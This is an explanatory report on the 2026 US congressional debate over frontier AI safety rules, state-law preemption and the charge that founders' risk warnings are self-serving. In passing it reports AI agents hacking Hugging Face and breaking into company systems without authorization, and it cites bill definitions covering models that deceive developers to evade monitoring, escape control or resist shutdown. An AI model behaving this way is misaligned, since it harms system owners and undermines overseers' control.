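# Arguments against federal AI regulation and the claim that AI risk warnings serve commercial interests

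## The proposed federal rules and the dispute over them

Since 2025, the United States Congress has debated whether to impose binding safety duties on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Supporters want outside audits, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents and, in some versions, a law that lets the government stop a model. Opponents include President Donald Trump, many Republican legislators and parts of the technology industry. They argue that such rules would slow American companies in a race with China, or that the government already has the powers it needs. Some also claim that the founders who warn of catastrophe want to shut out competitors, limit their exposure to lawsuits or make their products sound powerful. As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the proposed rules, and an election had just changed who will decide on them.

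### Frontier models and the law today

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators mostly count the arithmetic operations a developer spends on training, the process that sets a model's internal parameters. The leading House bill sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, which would take ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, nearly four months. This approach is older than the current bills. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses earlier definitions in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and in a California bill. The number of operations is a rough proxy because it measures the size of the training effort, not the danger of the resulting model, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from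 less computation.

No federal statute now requires the developer of a frontier AI model to test it for catastrophic dangers, report a failure or allow an audit. In August, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, showed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. Ordinary law still applies, including criminal law and product liability (the duty to pay for harm that a defective product causes). The other federal measures are voluntary. Shortly before June 4, 2026, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, the heads of six companies signed an accord with him on self-policing. Binding duties aimed at frontier developers exist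 only in state law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the House bill lists the main examples: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

Because of those state laws, much of the debate is about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt with a ceiling, which forbids states to add anything to the federal rule, or with a floor, which lets states be stricter but not more lenient. For example, the House bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while a 2026 Utah bill would have given them 15 days. If another state required reports within 24 hours, a ceiling would override both state rules, and a floor would override only Utah's.

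### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have provided help with a weapon beyond what public sources offer, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

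A developer's duties would increase with its size. Any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report, including its risk assessments, with each new model. It would also have 72 hours to tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security about a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of a model's parameters, a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over the previous three years would also have to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and pay an independent auditor to check each year that it is following the plan. A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization",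 which would report at least every six months. This organization would assess whether the plan itself is good enough, based on whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one at most 90, unless the Secretary renewed it on fresh findings. The company could ask for a hearing and then go to court. Violating an order would bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring ten years in prison. This part of the bill would also benefit developers, because no federal official, including the President, could use any other power to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe.

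Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, argued in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill does not favour large companies, because it reaches only a handful of companies and spares start-ups. The text mostly supports his claim, though the lowest tier has no revenue test, so a small firm that paid for a frontier-scale training run would also have to file the reports. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if someone learned to build a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, only Congress could extend the rules to that model. The bill gives immunity from lawsuits to the licensed verifiers but not to developers.

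Section 9(b) of the bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July would set a ceiling on state law in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, their protections for minors and their control over what state agencies buy. The ceiling has no expiry date. The three-year limit often attributed to the bill comes from a June discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which was broader and would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of a model. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, criticised the bill for the three-year limit as late as December.

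Trahan may replace that ceiling with a floor. She released a new summary with this change on November 19 but had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) record from September shows no further action. Like every unpassed bill of this Congress, it lapses in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

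### The other proposals

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been drafting a Senate bill whose terms are known publicly only from secondhand accounts. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report based on two aides, a lobbyist and a person familiar with the talks. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. As described, the draft goes further than the FRONTIER Act, under which the government can stop a model only if there is an imminent catastrophic risk. By mid-September,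 the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, deals only with shutdown. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training took more than $100 million of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Such a company would have to keep the technical means to stop the model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct by the model that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million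 in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. A company that refused would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both chambers in September. The bill would bar the release of superintelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across the board, and would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists some of the bill's criteria: the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorization, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. The bill's scope would depend heavily on whether a model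 must meet all of these criteria or only one, since AI agents have already broken into a company's systems without permission.

The White House, by contrast, asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework of March 20, 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists its requests as protecting children, keeping electricity costs from surging, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and educating Americans in using AI. None of these would require frontier developers to test, report or stop. The framework is not binding unless Congress turns it into a statute.

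### From the moratorium vote to the midterms

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025, required the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it denied part of a federal broadband subsidy to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state's statute.

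Pressure short of a court ruling may have had more effect. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that Fiefia's frontier AI bill, which had the same 10^26 threshold as the FRONTIER Act, was "unfixable". The bill cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a lighter one. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had sued over the old law, but no court had ruled yet, and it is hard to say how much the suits influenced the change.

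The argument about motives became public in September. Congress was already uneasy because in July agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had hacked the technology company Hugging Face. Early in September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The L.A. Times article *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* describes his worry that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one in July might be able to take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked machines, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

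Amodei proposed three steps, according to a September 2026 report by the news agency ANI on the reaction to the essay: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second may face a legal obstacle, since competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast to release products. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all said they agreed with Amodei, and Altman said OpenAI would delay its initial public offering until 2027 because of safety concerns.

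Trump answered on September 14, calling the idea that AI will take over the world and destroy humanity a "hoax" and writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reproduces the post in which he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, had said a day earlier that Congress could not impose a moratorium because China would overtake the United States.

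The November midterm elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Democrats still lack the 60 Senate votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster and the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a veto from Trump. A federal safety law therefore needs Republican votes and, most likely, the President's signature. Democrats also haven't settled whether federal rules should override state ones, and in early December AP found no agreement among lawmakers on the question.

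### Rule, warning and motive

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied to the companies on X that he supported their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were scary enough. But he objected to replacing product liability with a regulatory approval process. He also told the companies to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic, since a truly damaging cyberattack would expose them to massive claims. His points about the danger, the policy and the companies' motives are separate, and answering one does not settle the others.

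Economics and the record of earlier regulation can help show whether a rule is good, which depends on what it would prevent and what it would cost. Whether a warning is true depends on what AI systems can do and have done. Whether the person giving the warning gains by it depends on markets, lobbying and legal exposure. The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Amodei could be right about swarms of agents and the FRONTIER Act could still be a poor remedy, for example if the dangerous model came from a developer below its thresholds. Compulsory incident reports could be worth having even if his forecast were wrong, if only because they would help to show the error. A company can also profit from a rule that protects the public, as makers of smoke detectors do from building codes.

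The critics do not obviously agree even on whether the companies would gain from regulation. In his post, Trump assumes that strong regulation would ruin them, while Sacks suspects them of wanting a cartel and a shelter from lawsuits. Both could be right if mild rules help the companies and severe ones hurt them, but then the charge of self-interest depends on which bill is being considered.

Outsiders cannot inspect an unreleased model, so they have to take Amodei's and Altman's word for some claims. The two men's interest in being believed is a reason to give those claims less weight. It does not make the claims false, and it has no bearing on things outsiders can check, such as a break-in at another company. A company's testimony that nobody needs audits also deserves less weight if the company would have to pay for them.

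## What opponents of federal rules argue

Opponents of federal AI rules may object to a pause in development, a required licence before each model's release, state laws, or any new binding duty. House Speaker Mike Johnson mostly argues against a moratorium. David Sacks opposes approval before release. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, objects to the variety of state laws and wants a federal standard to replace them. Trump comes closest to rejecting every new rule. An argument that works against one of these measures may not apply to another. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, for example, would not delay the release of any model.

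Opponents' arguments depend on factual claims, such as that China is close behind or that a new agency would be slow. A politician's statement is good evidence of his position but little evidence for these claims.

### Losing the race to China

Johnson rejects a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quotes Trump's version of the argument, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Sacks claims that any AI regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints", according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026). Some opponents go further and say that any government restriction would give China the upper hand, according to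 a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *'I'm not a doomer'*.

The argument that federal rules would let China overtake the United States in AI holds only if a rule would noticeably slow American developers, China would not slow down as well, and the American lead is small enough for the delay to matter. Falling behind would also have to be worse than whatever the rule prevents.

The argument that regulation would let China catch up is a serious one against a moratorium but a fairly weak one against audits or incident reports. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies lead by six months and China keeps up its pace. A safety test that delays every release by six weeks while development continues would shrink the lead in released models once, to four and a half months. A rule that slows development itself by 10 percent would shrink the lead steadily and eliminate it after 60 months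 (six divided by 0.1). A complete halt would eliminate it in six months. The argument also applies to the "speed limit on recursive self-improvement" that Amodei proposed on November 30, in a second part of his September essay.

Kahn objects that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and AI-generated content. Those rules show that China regulates AI, but they don't show whether it would accept limits on its most capable models, which Sacks's argument depends on. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican in the House, has objected that pointing to China is not a policy.

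Anyone who takes the AI race seriously should also worry about selling chips to China. Johnson does, and he has supported adding export restrictions to the annual defense bill. The administration's record is harder to reconcile with Trump's slogan. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

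### Slow agencies and limited government

Sacks's best-known phrase is "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. Kahn quotes it from a mid-August post on X. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) transcribes, with evident sympathy, a spoken passage in which Sacks also used the phrase. The passage probably comes from the August 21 episode of *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosts, because Summify's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a machine-made summary of that episode, has the same phrase and comparisons.

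Sacks was criticizing a proposal by Demis Hassabis for a standards body like FINRA, the private organization that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight. He called the "self" in "self-regulatory" a "total fig leaf" because he expected the body to report to the government and to test and approve models before their release. He argued that models would then wait in line for approval, that the federal aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products, and that China would win in the meantime.

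The comparisons describe different kinds of delay. A motor-vehicle office is slow because many people share a few counters. Few companies train frontier models, so a similar queue would form only if there were very few testers. A new drug takes years largely because its maker must first run trials to produce evidence. This second kind of delay seems the more realistic danger for AI, since a law could demand proof of safety that nobody yet knows how to give.

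In both cases, though, the regulator must have the power to hold a model back until it approves. The FRONTIER Act gives that power only in an emergency. Sacks's argument is stronger against the Senate draft, which might let the government block an unsafe model, and against Amodei's November proposals, which would require testing and let the government prevent training and releases.

Sacks does not reject every supervisory body either. In July he set out five conditions under which a self-regulatory body could avoid capture by the companies it oversees, according to StationLM's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*, another machine-made summary. The August episode offered the film industry as an alternative model, because its trade association rates films without reporting to the government, and Summify lists Elon Musk as a supporter of that approach. In July the administration was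 considering an independent regulator that would vet the safety of AI models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). That proposal was closer to Hassabis's idea.

Other Republicans object on principle. Ralph Norman of South Carolina granted that voters want guardrails but told Reuters, "I'm for limited government." Roger Williams of Texas wanted to avoid "too much government drama" and to start by letting the private sector compete and grow. A preference for small government can't be refuted by measurement, but most people who hold it accept laws against harming others, so how it applies to AI depends on who would suffer in an accident. The case for government staying out is strong if a failed model hurts only the company and its willing customers, but much weaker if the model breaks into a stranger's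 computers.

Senator Rick Scott of Florida doubts that Congress is competent to regulate AI. In ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), he pointed out that Congress had failed to balance or even pass a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Scott is predicting that Congress will not act rather than arguing that it should not. His point could become an argument against acting with the added premise that a legislature that cannot revise its laws quickly should not write technical details, such as a computing threshold, into them.

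### Costs for small companies

Much of the cost of obeying a rule doesn't depend on a company's size. If a safety plan and its audits cost $5 million a year, that would be 10 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million and 0.1 percent for one that takes in $5 billion. Opponents conclude that regulation shuts out start-ups and slows innovation. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, made this argument about state laws at a December 1 panel that Keith covered. He said inconsistent requirements are especially expensive for smaller businesses and could lead some services to withdraw from a state.

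Amodei replies that the rules he favours spare small companies. He wrote in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies while "advantaging" their smaller competitors, usually through exemptions based on revenue or training costs. The FRONTIER Act has tiers of this kind, and a start-up that never trains a frontier model would have no obligations under it. Opponents of such a bill therefore need more than the argument that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies.

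Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter commentary, has a better argument. It concedes that a garage lab would not face a licensing board, but warns of a shortage of inspectors. In its hypothetical example, only three firms are qualified to assess frontier developers and each appointment takes nine months. Such a shortage could stop a company as effectively as a ban, and an established company could survive the wait more easily than a young one running out of capital. The sponsors foresaw this problem, since the bill tells the Government Accountability Office to examine the assessor market every year. The harm would also be smaller than under a licence, because the bill's verifiers would serve only the largest developers and would not approve each release. Still, nobody knows how many competent assessors exist, and the commentary is right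 that the number will affect how the law works in practice.

Open-weight models are a harder case because their developers cannot monitor or switch off the copies that other people run. One concern in the August *All-In* discussion was that holding open and closed models to the same standards could stifle the open ones. Sacks wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's own side considers it "too powerful to centralize". Amodei says he wants to leave room for open-weight models while addressing their specific risks. Nobody can recall a released model, which makes a shutdown duty very burdensome for these developers but is also the main reason to test a model before release.

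Kahn responds to the argument that regulation stifles competition by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite plenty of regulation. He grants that chains probably find it easier to comply. The example shows that competition can survive regulation, but it is weak evidence about frontier AI, where the price of computing already keeps most newcomers out.

### Existing law and self-policing

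Johnson says the AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". Trump says the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", though CBS News found it unclear which rules he meant. Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), which adds that Europe's strict liability rules start on December 9. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports Sacks's related argument that a company that wants to slow down needs nobody's permission.

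These are separate claims about the companies' restraint, the government's powers and the courts. Trump's claim is the easiest to illustrate. On June 12 the Commerce Department issued a national-security directive barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. The company says it had about 90 minutes' warning and received no specifics, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

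The government can evidently take a frontier model offline without a new statute. But the June order is a poor example of existing law as the light-touch option, because the FRONTIER Act would at least give the company a hearing. Emergency power also does not require companies to test their models or report accidents, so officials may not know when to use it.

Liability works only if victims can prove what caused their losses and the company can pay. Self-policing requires that a careful company not lose too much to a careless one. The opponents' case for self-policing conflicts with their argument about China. Johnson thinks America would lose its edge if it stopped while China continued. By the same reasoning, Anthropic would lose its edge if it slowed down while OpenAI continued, and telling each company that it is free to slow down does not remove that pressure. A defender of both positions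 could say that a few weeks' delay does a company little harm, and Anthropic did delay training its next model by at least six weeks, but the same should then be true of a few weeks' delay for the country.

### Fears without evidence

Trump calls the claim that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax". Johnson says such concerns are overstated. Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), "I think this is becoming a panic." In May 2025 he had called loss of control and widespread unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but said the worries had reached a level "that there's simply no evidence for".

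A safety rule has nothing to prevent if the danger is a hoax, but a danger that is real but exaggerated may still justify a rule, depending on what the rule costs. For example, a one-in-twenty yearly chance of a $1 billion incident is an expected loss of $50 million a year, and a cheap rule that removed much of that chance would be worth having. An opponent who rejects a rule because the danger is exaggerated therefore has to argue that the remaining risk is too small to justify the rule or that the rule would do little to reduce it.

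Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Reuters that "this talk about human extinction is over the top," but he still wanted Congress to pass safety standards by the end of the year. He feared that swarms of AI agents could take over a banking system, a water system or a hospital. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe also includes events far less severe than human extinction, so most of the case for the bill would stand even if extinction were shown to be unlikely.

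Sacks, too, seems to think the danger is real. On December 1 an account on X quoted him as saying that his biggest worry is a company training a superintelligence "to think of itself as a new species", free to reject human instructions. He called this "a recipe for Frankenstein" and had Anthropic and its model Claude in mind. This view is consistent with a belief in liability and competition, but not with dismissing loss of control as a fantasy.

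Some critics worry more about the effect of the warnings. On *All-In* in August, the investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei's pessimism had turned the public against AI and fed opposition to data centers, which could endanger American leadership. Amodei answered that the public distrusts the companies mainly because they have not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Baker could be right about the effect of the warnings whether the risk is large or small.

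### One national rulebook

Unlike the other opponents, CCIA wants a federal law. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," Schruers said at the December panel. He wants one consistent standard for all 50 states. As an example of conflict, he cites online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do so. He also fears that states will define AI products differently.

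Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade group CCIA, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. About $561 billion of it, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI. If state laws do little to slow adoption, the savings would be closer to $39 billion.

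Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills of all kinds introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Far fewer laws target frontier developers, who can often comply with several by following the strictest. That doesn't work when one law forbids what another requires, as in Schruers's example about age checks. CCIA's argument applies to frontier safety only if laws there also contradict each other, or if tracking several similar laws is very costly.

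A uniform federal rule could also be strict. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC, on the same panel, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally, which would give companies much of the consistency they ask for. CCIA has tended to resist demanding rules at both the state and federal levels. In May it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill that it said "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. When the White House published its framework in March, Schruers warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". He has been more open to audits, but said lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure, and suggested using international standards bodies.

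Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier AI bill the White House opposed, proposed that the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep responsibility for children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. This concedes a good deal to CCIA on frontier models. But Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill, including its safety protocols and incident reports, presumably because he does not expect Congress to act soon.

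### The censorship objection

After the midterms, Sacks added a free-speech argument. On the *All-In* episode of November 7, he predicted that Democrats would create a federal AI department and require its approval for every frontier model. He said regulators would give "their notes" and hold back any model whose developer ignored them. He expected the notes to concern "disinformation and misinformation and dissonant thought", like the government's pressure on social media companies during the COVID pandemic. He said the result would be surveillance and censorship "turbocharged by superintelligence".

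Part of the forecast has a basis in a real proposal. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, campaigned for a cabinet-level agency that could inspect labs, block releases, and order a pause or a shutdown. For the rest of the forecast to come true, officials would also need legal room to refuse a model because of the opinions it expresses. The FRONTIER Act gives them little room because it defines catastrophic risk narrowly, but a vaguer standard would give them more. Senate negotiators were discussing a duty to take "reasonable" precautions, and Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable, according to a copy of its report in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Opponents who fear censorship therefore have good reason to insist on narrow grounds for refusing a model and quick access to a court. They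 have less reason to prefer the current arrangement, under which Anthropic says it received no specifics before its models became unavailable in June. Sacks defended the administration in that dispute the next day.

### Divisions among Republicans

Senate Majority Leader John Thune rejects the idea that safety rules must make America lose the AI race. He said on September 14 that Congress can set guardrails against the gravest threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead". The draft he was discussing with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would have let the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Warner, who was reviewing the bill, complained that much of it dealt with reports after an incident. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end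 of the month. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, had already said he did not see a solution that would reach a vote.

Cruz's part in those talks does not show that he supports AI regulation in general. On September 30 he alone blocked a bill by his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The draft he was negotiating would also have given opponents of state AI laws the preemption they want.

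Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, disputed Trump's use of the word "hoax" but wanted industry to lead. He suggested that companies work out how to regulate themselves, in a kind of Manhattan Project, and that Congress could then turn some of their rules into law. Josh Hawley of Missouri trusts the companies far less. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have proposed a program in the Energy Department to test advanced AI. Hawley also wants a law that would make companies liable for designing agents recklessly and expose them to criminal charges if they knew of the danger and failed to create reasonable safeguards.

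Hawley says he does not know whether AI threatens humanity's existence. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as saying at a hearing, "At the end of the day, they're a product." Like Sacks, he trusts liability law and dislikes letting the companies write their own rules. He also opposes giving them an antitrust exemption. But he thinks liability law needs strengthening, whereas Sacks presents it as an alternative to regulation.

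In the House, Mike Lawler of New York joined a Democrat in September to announce the Stop Rogue AI Act. WLRN reports that under the bill, a federal standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would work out methods for finding AI agents and keeping them under control. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the kill-switch bill, now co-chairs an AI safety and innovation caucus that has more than two dozen members.

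The midterms have changed what opponents can expect from delay. Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. By late November, House Republicans hoped to pass an AI bill from the summer before the new Congress meets on January 3, according to Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote it (reported in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). The bill would give a federal center for AI standards and testing $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. A Republican who would have preferred no law may now want a mild one quickly, before Democrats can write a stricter one. Democrats will still need at least four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Thune, Cruz and Hawley have said they want a law of some kind. But Thune and Cruz were negotiating one that overrides state rules, which Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat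 on the Commerce Committee, opposes if the federal standard is too weak.

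## The claim that warnings serve the people who give them

Several opponents of federal rules also claim that AI founders benefit from their own warnings. This claim takes at least four forms. The first is that founders want rules their rivals cannot afford to follow. The second is that warnings can help sales by making a product sound powerful or creating demand for protection against the danger. The third, made by some critics, many of whom favour regulation, is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI does today. The fourth is that founders are insincere, because a person who believed the warnings would stop building AI, or at least would not sell shares in it.

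A founder may fear his own product and still want a law that ruins his competitors, so the charge of self-interest can be true even if the charge of insincerity is false. Some of the charges also rest on conflicting assumptions. The claim that warnings are a sales tactic assumes that they attract buyers, while Senator Bernie Moreno's charge of insincerity assumes that they ought to frighten buyers off. Politicians still switch easily between the charges. In Raw Story's *I'm not buying it* (2026), Senator Rick Scott recalls that people who asked him for regulation when he was governor of Florida wanted no competition. He then adds that nobody with a family should build something that is going to kill their family.

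### Rules that rivals cannot afford

Ted Cruz told Raw Story that he had heard "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies". Rent-seeking means trying to profit from favourable government rules instead of from better or cheaper products. The charge goes back at least to 2023. In May of that year, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licences. He also said the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source developers. Dario Amodei asked the same committee that summer for a "testing and auditing regime", as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* recalls. Altman's licensing proposal fits the claim that companies want rules to keep competitors out better than Amodei's auditing proposal does, because a newcomer without a licence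 cannot operate.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen replied to such proposals in June 2023 with an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers, in which Baptists support a ban on alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers support it because it brings them customers. In his account, the bootleggers included AI executives who wanted a government-protected cartel. In October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's Brain research team, said some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture.

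These critics had interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and Meta was giving away the parameters of its Llama models. Those interests are as good a reason to check their claims as Altman's position is to check his.

Vice President JD Vance has made this argument in office. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he said officials should ask whether safety rules requested by a "massive incumbent" would benefit the public or the incumbent. In September 2026 he told reporters that the companies' requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to CBS News. He also said that AI obviously carries risks, and concluded only that "we just have to be careful about this". This is a modest and reasonable use of the argument, because it only gives Congress another reason to read a bill closely.

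David Sacks went further in May 2025, when he said that Anthropic presented legitimate concerns in their most sensational form to get headlines, and that "there is an agenda here", according to Freedom Bunker (2026). His best-known attack came that October, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Clark had questioned motives too, writing that some people were spending huge sums to persuade the public that AI is only a tool. Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups.

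Amodei answered that Anthropic works with tens of thousands of start-ups and that harming them would make no sense for the company, according to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*. This is only a partial answer, because Anthropic gains from start-ups that buy access to its models but could still want fewer that train competing ones. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it.

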